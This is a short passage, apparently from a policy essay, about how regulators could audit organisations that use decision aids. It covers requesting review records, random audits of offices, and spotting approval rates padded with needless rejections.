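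An unusual rate can also justify asking an organisation for evidence that only it has, such as review times, the documents that staff opened, and a checked sample of approvals. This would be fairer than treating the rate as a violation, because an organisation with an accurate aid could show that the aid is accurate. If an organisation kept no such records, a regulator could reasonably give little weight to its claim that people reviewed the output carefully.

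Some organisations will try to avoid attention by keeping their rates ordinary, so regulators should also audit a few offices at random, including ones with normal-looking figures. An office that had padded its rate with needless rejections would then risk auditors opening those files and finding no reason for the rejections.
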